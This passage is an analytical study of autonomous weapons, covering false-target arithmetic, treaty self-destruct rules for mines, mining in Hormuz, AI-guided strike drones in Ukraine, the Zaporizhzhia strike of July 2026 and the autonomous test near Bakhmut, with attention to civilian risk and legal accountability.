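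A weapon that circles is likely to examine the same object more than once. If it passes each of the 50 look-alikes six times, and every pass carries an independent 1 per cent risk of a false match, the chance of at least one false match rises from 39 to 95 per cent. It would rise less if the weapon's sensor recorded much the same image each time. If the weapon examines each object only once, but five more look-alikes drive in every hour for six hours, it examines 80 objects instead of 50, and the chance is 55 per cent.

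If the weapon can strike only once, the presence of real targets lowers the risk that it hits a look-alike. Suppose the area also contains five enemy trucks that the weapon always recognises, and it comes across everything in random order. The chance that its one strike hits a look-alike is then about 8 per cent. If the trucks have driven off before it arrives, the chance is back to 39 per cent. Out-of-date information is therefore dangerous both because civilians may have entered the area and because the targets that would have ended the weapon's search may have left.

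A commander can also use the formula to set the search area. For small risks, the chance of a false match is close to *m*, so the largest acceptable area is roughly the tolerable chance divided by *n* × *f*. If the tolerable chance is one in a thousand, the largest area is 0.001 / 0.005, or 0.2 square kilometres. To search the full 100 square kilometres at the same risk, the weapon could wrongly accept only about one look-alike in 50,000.

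For a mine, the risk depends on traffic over time rather than on area. The American BLU-91/B, an anti-tank mine scattered by aircraft, can be set to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026). Suppose two civilian trucks a day pass within range of the mine, each has a one-in-ten chance of setting it off, and nothing else can set it off. The chance that the mine hits a civilian truck is about 3 per cent at the four-hour setting, 33 per cent at 48 hours and 95 per cent at 15 days. The sensor is the same in all three cases, so the choice of setting matters far more here than any likely improvement to the mine.

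### What a radar signal settles

Harpy's large search area would be alarming if the weapon were looking for trucks. A narrow target profile helps mainly by reducing *n*, the number of things that could be mistaken for a target. If there is one misleading transmitter per 1,000 square kilometres, a 100-square-kilometre search with the same 1 per cent error rate gives an expected 0.001 false matches, compared with 0.5 for the trucks. The signal also shows that the radar is switched on at that moment, whereas a satellite picture may show equipment that broke down months ago.

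Since a military radar is a military objective by nature, a correct match usually settles the target's legal status, but it may not show whose radar it is. The F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot battery in 2003 had detected a real radar, but it was American. Opposing armies may also use the same model. Both Russia and Ukraine had S-300 air-defence systems when their full-scale war began. A commander can protect friendly batteries by keeping the search area away from them, provided that they don't move.

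The signal also does not show who is near the radar. The truck carrying it may be in a field or next to a block of flats. Suppose that 20 munitions each strike a real enemy radar, and one radar in ten is close enough to homes for the explosion to reach them. Two of the strikes then endanger civilians, even though the rate of false matches is zero. A smaller warhead, a search area that leaves out towns, or a camera with a radio link that lets a person look before the dive would reduce that number, but a better radar receiver would not. The enemy can jam the camera's radio link, however, which is a weakness that Harpy avoids.

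An opponent may also exploit the narrow profile, for example by placing a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar where a strike would do no military damage. A decoy in open ground wastes the attacker's munition. If the decoy is beside a clinic, the defender has broken the law by using civilians as a shield, but the patients keep their legal protection. The ICRC says users must understand how a weapon responds to deception before they activate it.

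The ICRC notes that if loitering weapons attack radars as part of a wider operation against an air-defence system, the user may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Destroying one radar may open a route for many aircraft, which can justify more expected civilian harm than the loss of the radar alone would. The commander still needs an estimate of that harm, and the radar's signal provides no information about it.

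### Limits that treaties already require

States have required built-in safety features in weapons of this kind for more than a century. The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) requires three kinds of naval weapon to become harmless after they escape their user's control: an unanchored contact mine within one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

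These rules limit exposure without requiring the weapon to identify anything. In a two-knot current, a loose mine drifts less than four kilometres in an hour, so the user knows roughly which ships it could meet. Each rule also ends the danger after a physical event or a short time limit, either of which a simple mechanism can detect.

The rest of the convention is weaker. States whose mines did not yet meet its requirements only had to convert them "as soon as possible". The rules also bind only if every state in the war is a party, and a later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, finds that for this reason the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure without contact. The study still concludes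 that the convention has shaped the customary law on sea mines.

On land, the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have a self-destruct mechanism and to self-deactivate, which means that they stop working permanently when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

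If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all become active, as many as 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, and ten may still be working after four months. Battery depletion therefore has to disable at least 99 of every 100 mines whose self-destruct mechanism failed. It is well suited to this because a battery runs down without anything having to work correctly. But a deactivated mine still contains explosive, and nobody who finds one can tell by looking that its battery is dead.

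The protocol allows hand-laid anti-personnel mines to lack both features if the army marks and fences the area, has soldiers monitor it, and clears the mines before leaving. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish controls on the weapon from controls on its environment, and here the treaty allows either. The timer still works if the army has to retreat and can no longer guard the fence that keeps civilians out.

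Most states later decided these rules were not enough for mines that people set off, and banned such mines in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. *Amended Protocol II* remains much looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, requiring self-destruction or neutralisation and a back-up only "to the extent feasible" and giving no failure rates. In later negotiations on anti-vehicle mines, limits on their active life were among the most controversial issues, according to a 2006 negotiating paper published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

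The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area, but its definition leaves out most sensor-fuzed shells. To be exempt, a munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. If a munition carries nine warheads, the most allowed, and each searches 0.03 square kilometres, together they cover at most 0.27 square kilometres. At the density and error rate in the truck example, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 740.

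This exception limits the number of warheads, but not the area or time that each may search, and it sets no maximum failure rate. A designer could in principle meet all five conditions with nine munitions that each circle for hours. Existing sensor-fuzed shells pose a low risk largely because they fall and reach the ground within seconds.

Designers of longer-lasting weapons have to build such a limit in. A timer is more dependable than a map boundary because it needs no outside signal. A boundary works only while the weapon can determine its position, and jamming can block the satellite signals it uses for this. The two work better together, because if a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour loses its position, a 20-minute timer still keeps it within 60 kilometres of where that happened, ignoring wind. The ICRC wants self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, in every autonomous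 weapon that its user cannot monitor and deactivate, but it holds that such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions. States are debating whether to set legal limits on how long and over what area autonomous weapons can operate.

### When the timer is not enough

In March 2026, photographs showed anti-tank mines scattered near villages outside the Iranian city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that four munitions experts who examined the pictures for the Washington Post identified the mines as American BLU-91/Bs. The United States is the only party to the war known to have the Gator system, which drops these mines. They lay about three miles from a ballistic-missile site, so the aim may have been to keep mobile launchers from reaching their missiles. CBS News could not independently verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment.

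A vehicle mine has some advantages for the purpose the experts suggest, because missile launchers are large and may have to use particular roads at times the attacker can't predict. But a Human Rights Watch adviser told CBS News that other kinds of vehicle could also set off the magnetic sensor. Like a radar signal, a magnetic disturbance gives some information about the object but none about the people near it. It is less specific than a radar signal because many heavy civilian vehicles also contain a lot of steel.

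Common Dreams reported that a man died when he picked up a mine that had landed near his car. If the report is accurate, it does not show that the self-destruct mechanism failed, because the mine may still have been within its set time. A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but it does not protect someone who finds the mine before the time runs out. Self-destruction can also injure people, because the mine explodes hours or days after landing and nobody nearby knows when it will happen.

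TWZ notes that these mines also do not always destroy themselves when they should. After the 1991 Gulf War, clearance teams in Kuwait found American scatterable mines that had not self-destructed. In Yemen in 2015, investigators found unexploded warheads from American CBU-105 sensor-fuzed bombs, which were supposed to destroy or disable themselves if they found no target. Each of those bombs carries 40 warheads, too many to qualify for the exception in the cluster-munitions treaty.

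A laboratory failure rate can be a poor guide to such cases. Mines may land in mud, sand or trees, or sit in a depot for decades before use, and a fault in one production batch can affect thousands of them. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon what precautions it takes against the failure of these munitions and whether it had warned civilians. A warning can protect people even if the timer fails, and *Amended Protocol II* requires one when scattered mines may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit".

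Mines remain the clearest example of what happens when weapons stay armed after their purpose has ended. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a total that includes victims of unexploded ordnance as well as mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The total does not measure how often self-destruct mechanisms fail, since many of the devices never had one. Improvised mines caused the largest share of casualties in 2024, with 2,077, compared with 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025).

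The same charity reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to leave the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025. If they lay anti-personnel mines again, the quality of the timers, fences and records will matter much more.

### Empty sea and desert

If long searches are dangerous because of what else is in the area, they might be acceptable where there are only targets. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would most likely appear first where there are few or no civilians, such as under the sea, in the air or in space. It also said militaries have a reason to want them under water, because communication there is difficult and a person often cannot approve each attack.

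The arithmetic supports this argument. With one look-alike per 10,000 square kilometres and a 1 per cent error rate, a weapon could search 1,000 square kilometres with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match. There are also few bystanders in mid-ocean, and a torpedo that hits a warship there is unlikely to harm anyone on shore.

However, an area has to stay empty for as long as the weapon stays armed. Commercial ships largely avoided the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*. They had left because of the war and would return when it was safe, so the lack of traffic that spring did not mean the strait would stay empty while a mine laid there was armed. American forces spent four months secretly clearing mines so that ships could return.

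A strait that has been cleared of mines can be mined again. *US cleared Hormuz mines. Iran may have found a new way* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes Iranian sea mines that rockets can deliver into shipping lanes from a distance. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 29 November, American forces destroyed an uncrewed Iranian vessel that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Faster ways of laying mines make it harder for a ship's captain to know whether a route that was safe last week is still safe.

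The sea also contains many more objects than people. Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz Were Actual Mines* (2026) reports that American forces found over 200 mine-like objects in the strait, of which only 11 were mines. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a report by Axios that cited US officials. About 19 in 20 of the objects were harmless. This hardly matters for a robot that destroys mines, because each mistake only wastes an explosive charge and perhaps destroys an old barrel, so long as no diver or cable is nearby. A similar share of false alarms would be intolerable for a weapon that hunts crewed submarines.

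A desert's average population density is seldom a good guide to how many people a weapon will encounter, because people gather at wells and along roads, and military vehicles often use the same roads. If all 50 look-alikes in a 100-square-kilometre area are on one highway, a weapon that follows the highway will encounter all of them, and one that searches only the open ground will encounter none. The commander needs to know the density of look-alikes along the weapon's actual route and consider whether fighting elsewhere could soon send refugees along it.

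Letting a weapon search an empty area for a long time is easiest to justify if the attacker can keep the area empty or recall the weapon when that changes. Warning ships to stay out of a marked zone works for a few days if captains receive the warning and have another route. It works much less well in a strait, where captains may have to either enter the zone or not sail. A recall command may never reach a weapon under water, so the weapon's time limit has to be short enough for the original check of the area to remain valid.

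The CNAS presentation also warned that autonomous weapons under the sea, in space or in cyberspace could be quite troubling for strategic stability, the chance that a crisis stays short of war. It compared the danger with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another too fast for people to step in and prices fell by almost 10 per cent within minutes. Rival states' weapons could interact similarly, since neither state is likely to show the other its software.

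A weapon that searches for hours can start a crisis even without reacting quickly. If it sinks the wrong country's submarine, dozens of sailors will probably die, even if no civilians are within a hundred kilometres, and the submarine's government might think the attack was deliberate. If the submarine carried nuclear missiles, that government might fear that a wider attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Before launching such a weapon, a navy would need to know whose submarines might pass through the area, but states take great care to hide this information.

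## Strike drones in Ukraine and the Zaporizhzhia deaths of July 2026

Strike drones in Ukraine have become more autonomous mainly because of jamming. To get round it, both armies first used software that could finish an attack a person had begun, then started testing drones that pick the final target themselves. In July 2026, one of these drones apparently killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

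### How jamming changed the drones

Many of the small strike drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from an onboard camera. A jammer can cut either the control signal or the video. Defenders tend to put jammers near what they want to protect, so the pilot often loses the drone shortly before it arrives. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of manually steered drones at around 10 to 20 per cent and attributes the low rate to jamming and a lack of pilot skill.

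Both armies responded with terminal guidance, which keeps the drone on the target its pilot has marked even if the link then fails. The Decoder describes an early case in which a pilot flew a drone up to a Russian tank, jamming cut the link, and the drone finished the attack alone. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers announced serial production of a similar drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025. Its operators choose the target, and the drone can then strike without them.

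CSIS reports that similar software raises the success rate to about 70 to 80 per cent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. The Kyiv Independent cites preliminary results from the manufacturer Yaroslav Azhnyuk that show a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, for one brigade using his products. The two figures may not be independent, because CSIS also interviewed manufacturers. Success is also loosely defined. CSIS notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of its target.

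In 2026, Ukraine ran its first large test of such software under a single set of rules. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the testers recommended their products for purchase. This is a low bar, since a drone with a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would have a 50% chance of passing.

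The ministry says a human still decides on every strike. But LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) describes the drones as acquiring the vehicle independently, so it isn't clear how much of the selection the software did. Whether a pilot or the software picks the target matters far more on a road with civilian traffic than on a test range where only one vehicle is moving.

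Terminal guidance is spreading quickly, though from a small base. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and the test, but gives no starting number.

### The tests in Crimea

In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, announced the first combat use of a "mother drone" that carries two small strike drones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines. The small drones can find and hit aircraft, air-defence systems and other valuable targets by themselves, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s AI-powered ‘mother drone’ sees first combat use, minister says*. Around the same time, however, CSIS concluded that real autonomy was not yet present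 on the battlefield, and Azhnyuk thought one-off demonstrations were feasible but did not expect mass deployment soon.

Fedorov later spent six months as defence minister before President Zelensky dismissed him. In Kramer's New York Times interview, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026), he said that in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. The drone was not yet in mass production. The interview gives no number of strikes, hit rate or type of target. Fedorov also said he might work on this weapon, among other technologies, if he moved to a private company, so he has some interest in its success.

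Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that nobody had reported any deaths from the Crimean tests. This is weak evidence of safety, because Russia controls the territory and outsiders cannot easily inspect the strike sites. Crimea has towns and ordinary traffic as well as bases. An independent assessment would require data on what else was in each search area and how many of the objects hit were of the intended kind.

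The tests are also hard to reconcile with Ukraine's own policy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports an earlier test near Bakhmut that killed two Russian soldiers, but says Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Ukraine may exempt trials from this rule, or count the decision to launch as the human decision. In the second case, the ministry's assurance that a human decides would not distinguish these drones from landmines, which people also decide to deploy.

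LB.ua reported in October 2026 that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, a drone that can operate with or without a pilot and comes from a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. With the same weapon, a commander could therefore let either a pilot or the drone itself select the target.

### The strike of 6 July

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and simple parts, with a range of up to 40 kilometres. The standard version needs a pilot and a radio link. On 3 July 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version in large numbers. This version uses only a camera and a computer to navigate, search for a target and make the final dive, according to *Russia’s AI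 drone can’t be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). It sends no radio signals, so the radio detectors that many Ukrainians use give no warning of it.

Three days later, a group of about six drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia. The fullest account of what followed is a New York Times investigation, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Russian operators had programmed one of the drones to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. Instead, the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin,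 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Nearly all the evidence about the drone comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They found no antennas, and none of the drones in the group had transmitted radio signals. They found small Nvidia computers and could read the data because it was not encrypted. It included pictures of the terrain along the route and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

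The lack of an antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. Someone could still have controlled it through a fibre-optic cable, which Russia was also testing on the Molniya, though investigators would probably have noticed a spool of fibre. It could also have been a simpler drone that flies to a preset point without selecting a target.

The computer and the terrain pictures do not rule out that simpler drone either. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the module costs a few hundred dollars and can do many jobs. Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile in August. The terrain pictures may only have guided the drone's flight, as similar pictures have guided the Tomahawk since the 1980s, according to the Molfar Intelligence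 Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian autonomous weapons.

So the claim that the drone could select its own target depends mainly on the code, which the public knows only through Ukrainian officials' statements. The officials represent one side in the war, but they had good access to the evidence, and some of what they said has outside support. They showed Times reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its Jetson Orin model.

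It is less certain that the readable computer came from the drone that killed the three people. Kramer describes it as the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", whereas The Insider reports that the Nvidia modules were in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The investigators may have had to infer what the destroyed drone contained from intact ones of the same type. The inference is reasonable, but a published list of the fragments would make it much stronger.

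Even if the code came from the fatal drone, it would show only what the drone could recognise, not whether the drone had recognised anything before it hit the wall. The drone may have selected a tank and flown straight towards it, or it may still have been navigating to the station. In the second case, an autonomous weapon killed these people before it had selected a target.

Whether the drone counts as autonomous also depends on the definition. A person had chosen the petrol station, and the tanks and pumps at one station are arguably a "specific target group", which would make the drone only semi-autonomous under the American directive. It would more easily count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

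Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian deaths. That careful wording is probably right, though Russian drones with similar software may have attacked civilians earlier. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 and then dived at cars and people in its market.

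### Which error killed three people

The accounts of the strike contain at least three distinct failures, and misidentifying the target does not appear to be one of them.

**The choice of a petrol station** was a human decision. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia had been testing its autonomous drones on civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks, and on military recruitment centres. A petrol station normally serves civilians, though it can become a military objective if, for example, an army regularly fuels its vehicles there. None of the accounts mentions such use. The choice also fits a wider campaign. In July 2026 RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reported that Russia had destroyed more than 150 Ukrainian petrol stations in three months with a different drone, the Geran-2.

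Better image recognition would not have corrected this decision. With perfect software, the drone would have found the propane tanks and dived into them, and the explosion might have killed more people. When the person who sets the target profile chooses an unlawful target, greater accuracy makes the weapon more dangerous to civilians.

The collision with the building was a flight failure. A drone can misjudge where a wall is or how sharply it can turn even if it identifies every propane tank correctly. Better obstacle avoidance might have saved the people near that wall, but it would also have allowed the drone to continue to the station. The same failure in a supply robot would have destroyed the vehicle and its load, but this one killed three people because the drone carried a warhead that could explode wherever it crashed.

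**Nobody checked for people nearby.** A profile for propane tanks contains no information about bystanders, and without a link nobody could look through the camera. Better recognition could have helped if somebody had programmed the drone to detect people and stop the attack when it did. Software can learn to recognise people as readily as trucks. It would still miss anyone inside the station's shop or behind a wall, and it would have to detect the others early enough for the drone to turn away.

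Such a function is useful only to an attacker who wants to spare civilians. According to Kramer, some experts argue that law should one day require weapons to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit. They have a point about lawful attacks, where a weapon that can turn away from a bus is better than one that cannot. But the Molniya had a camera and a computer and apparently used them only to fly and find its target.

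It isn't clear that a pilot would have done better. A pilot with the same order might have steered round the building and hit the tanks. But the Molniya's operators could only guess who would be there when it arrived, while a pilot could have seen a young woman running and turned away. If the pilot had attacked anyway, investigators could later have asked why.

### Why recognition gets worse in battle

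The software that identifies a propane tank or a truck learns from example images. It performs less well on images that differ from those examples, as many battlefield images do.

Distance is the simplest cause. Suppose a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view. At one kilometre, that view is about 1,150 metres wide, so a six-metre truck seen from the side is about seven pixels long. At 300 metres, it is about 22. CSIS reports that recognition in combat now works at one kilometre on average, up from 300 metres, and at two kilometres in the best conditions. A narrower lens puts more pixels on the truck but shows less of the street around it, which makes people nearby easier to miss.

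An unfamiliar angle can be as harmful as distance. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained it "in virtual reality". Designers can produce simulated images cheaply and from any angle. But a simulation leaves out much of the dirt, glare, rust and clutter of a real street, and software can rely on details that exist only in the simulation.

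Smoke, shadows and trees change the image during the attack. Azhnyuk told The Kyiv Independent that simple terminal guidance follows a patch of pixels and fails when a vehicle drives through a shadow or past a line of trees. A drone that loses its target this way may crash in a field or continue towards whatever now looks most like the lost patch. The second outcome is worse because the drone then attacks something other than the target a person selected.

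War also changes how vehicles look. Netting and improvised armour can make a tank hard to recognise. A burnt-out tank may still look enough like a working one to attract an attack, and a decoy is designed to do so. CSIS claims that AI software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also writes that the software needs continuous new data as the enemy changes its methods. Any measured accuracy therefore goes out of date, and an army may use a tested drone against vehicles that look different from those in the test.

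Whether a poor image causes a wrongful attack can depend on the software's rule for choosing targets. If the software strikes only when the match is good enough, smoke will mostly make it miss real targets. The risk of a wrongful attack is greater if it must always strike the best match available, because in a street without tanks that may be a water tank. Designers have a reason to choose the second rule when a drone can't return to its user, because a drone that doesn't strike is wasted.

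The hit rates from 2025 and 2026 do not measure this risk. A hit rate is the share of drones that reach the intended target. If 80 drones in 100 succeed, the rate is the same whether the other 20 crashed in fields or struck ambulances. The Zaporizhzhia drone would count as one miss. To judge safety, an army would have to record where the failed drones ended up, and also count the attacks in which the software selected the wrong object and the drone hit it.

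### What a confidence score means

Recognition software usually attaches a score to each label, such as 0.94 for "tank". In many systems, this score is closer to a measure of how well "tank" fits compared with the other labels the software can assign than to a 94 per cent chance that the object is a tank.

In a common method, the software first gives each label a raw number *z*, and then turns the numbers into scores that add up to one:

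score for label *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all labels *j*).

Suppose the software can only label objects as tanks, trucks or cars, and the camera is pointed at a haystack. The raw numbers are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car. The score for tank is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 0.94. The score is high because the haystack resembles a tank much more than it resembles a truck or a car. A fourth label for "none of these" helps mainly with the kinds of harmless object that the designers included in training.

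The scores also tend to be too high. Training pushes the score of the correct label towards one, and can keep doing so after the software labels every training image correctly. The software may then produce very high scores on new images, including those it gets wrong.

Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Among objects that score 0.9 for tank, nine in ten should be tanks. Engineers can check this against images the software has not seen and lower any scores that are too high. The adjustment remains valid only while later images resemble the ones in the check.

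A change in the mix of objects can make the scores wrong even if every image is clear. Suppose the engineers calibrated the software on equal numbers of tanks and tractors, so that a score of 0.9 meant nine tanks for every tractor. The army then uses it in farmland with 20 tractors for every tank. The objects that the software still scores at 0.9 will now include nine tanks for every 20 tractors, so the chance that such an object is a tank is 9/29, or about 31 per cent.

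More pictures from the same angle may not help much, because they may all lead to the same mistake. Approaching the object gives better information but leaves less time to turn away.

A commander can still reasonably call off an attack because of a low score. But a high score is a weak reason to attack without another source of information, such as a person looking at the image or recent scouting that found no tractors in the area.

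### When the link is lost

The designer of a remotely piloted weapon has to decide what it will do if it loses contact with the pilot. It can break off the attack, disarm or destroy itself, continue towards the target that the pilot marked, or search for a target of its own. Russia has already chosen to have some of its weapons continue. The Molfar study describes drones and missiles that lock on to a target and keep guiding themselves after they lose contact.

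The military argument against breaking off is strong. If every drone broke off when it lost its signal, a defender with a good jammer could stop most attacks. The success rate might fall back towards the 10 to 20 per cent that CSIS gives for manual control. A unit would then need an average of five to ten drones for each success, compared with 1.25 to 1.4 at the higher rates. Each additional flight also exposes the pilot, and Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets.

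However, those higher rates come from drones that a person had aimed, and CSIS states that humans still made the decisions to engage. The figures therefore support letting a drone finish an attack on the target its pilot chose, but not letting it look for another. Searching for a new target would turn a drone with terminal guidance into an autonomous weapon just when nobody can watch it.

How safe it is for the drone to finish its attack depends on how much can change after the pilot last sees the target. The following table is based on assumed speeds of 30 metres a second for the drone, 5 kilometres an hour for a person walking, and 50 kilometres an hour for a car.

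| Distance to target when the link fails | Time to impact | How far a person can walk | How far a car can drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 10 s | 14 m | 140 m |
| 500 m | 17 s | 23 m | 230 m |
| 1,000 m | 33 s | 46 m | 460 m |
| 2,000 m | 67 s | 93 m | 930 m |

The shortest distance is the recognition range CSIS gives for older systems, and the longest is its figure for the best conditions today. A longer range is a military advantage because the drone can lock on before it nears the jammer. But it also means the drone can fly for more than a minute with no one able to stop it, and the soldiers it is attacking could surrender in that time.

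A version of the rule for when to check first applies to this choice. Let *c* be the chance that the strike has become wrong since the pilot last saw the target, *H* the harm it would then do, and *L* what the attacker loses by breaking off. Finishing is better when *cH* < *L*. If *H* is 100 and *L* is 2, the drone should finish only if *c* is below 2 per cent. For an attack on a moving tank, *c* may be far below 2 per cent on a stretch of front that civilians left years ago, but it could easily be higher in a town street. So the default should depend on where the drone is, and the commander can set it before launch.

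A person can use a map to set in advance where a drone may attack. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. A similar map could let a drone finish its attack over the front line but make it break off over a village. The map has to be recent. If the drone works out its position by comparing camera images with stored ones, smoke can make it harder for the drone both to tell where the boundary is and to recognize the target.

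A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable doesn't need radio, so its pilot can watch the target until impact despite jamming. Where cable works, jamming is therefore a poor argument for taking the decision to strike away from a person. Euromaidan Press reports that such drones are already in use around Kharkiv and that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which would extend the method to much greater distances. A cable can snag or break, so the drone still needs a default action for when it loses the link.

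Self-destruction is not always the safest default. It harms nobody over open ground, but over a busy street it does much the same harm as an attack. Disarming the warhead avoids that, although the explosive and the falling drone remain dangerous. The drone could also return to its own side if it can navigate without a link and the crew there is ready for an armed drone to land.

According to Euromaidan Press, the autonomous Molniya does have a self-destruct mechanism, but it is meant to keep Ukraine from examining the drone's contents. A separate circuit sets off the explosive when somebody opens the top cover. Some of these drones have landed in Zaporizhzhia without exploding, and the circuit is an additional danger to anyone who finds one.

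A default action for lost links would not have changed the strike of 6 July, because that drone had no link. Only limits that work without contact with an operator could have mattered, such as a time limit or a warhead that arms only after the software has matched a target and found a clear path to it. Such a warhead might have stayed inert when the drone hit the wall, but it would not have protected people at the petrol station if the drone had got round the building.

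## Autonomous attacks on soldiers: the test near Bakhmut

In 2024, ten small Ukrainian drones searched an area near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and attacked what they found without any further human action. They reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the test public on 10 June 2026. A soldier can surrender, and so stop being a lawful target, within seconds. A weapon that recognises every soldier correctly may therefore still attack people whom the law protects.

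### What people chose and what the software selected

The details come from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, as reported in dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026). He said the drones made a preset flight of three to five kilometres, which took about ten minutes, and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets. People therefore chose the area, the number of drones and the time of launch, while the software selected whom and what to hit. Nobody could call off an attack, because the drones had no radio link and sent back no video.

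Somebody must also have set the target profile, but the reports do not describe it. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Taken literally, this means the software didn't distinguish soldiers from anyone else, and civilians were protected only by the choice of area. He was probably exaggerating, since the drones needed some way to tell targets from objects such as trees. Still, none of the reports mentions a feature that would have made a drone break off an attack on a person.

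The flight also made the last human check of the area less reliable. Even if someone had looked just before launch, people from the surrounding two square kilometres could have walked to any given spot before the search began.

Afterwards, people flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That is few targets for ten drones, and nobody has explained what happened to the drones that did not hit a soldier or the truck. The later pictures could show who was dead, but not what the soldiers had been doing when the drones reached them. One of them may already have been wounded or been trying to surrender.

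Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that this gap makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. When a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what its camera recorded, even after the strike. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone unforeseeably killed a protected person out of sight would probably never face prosecution.

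### How well the account is supported

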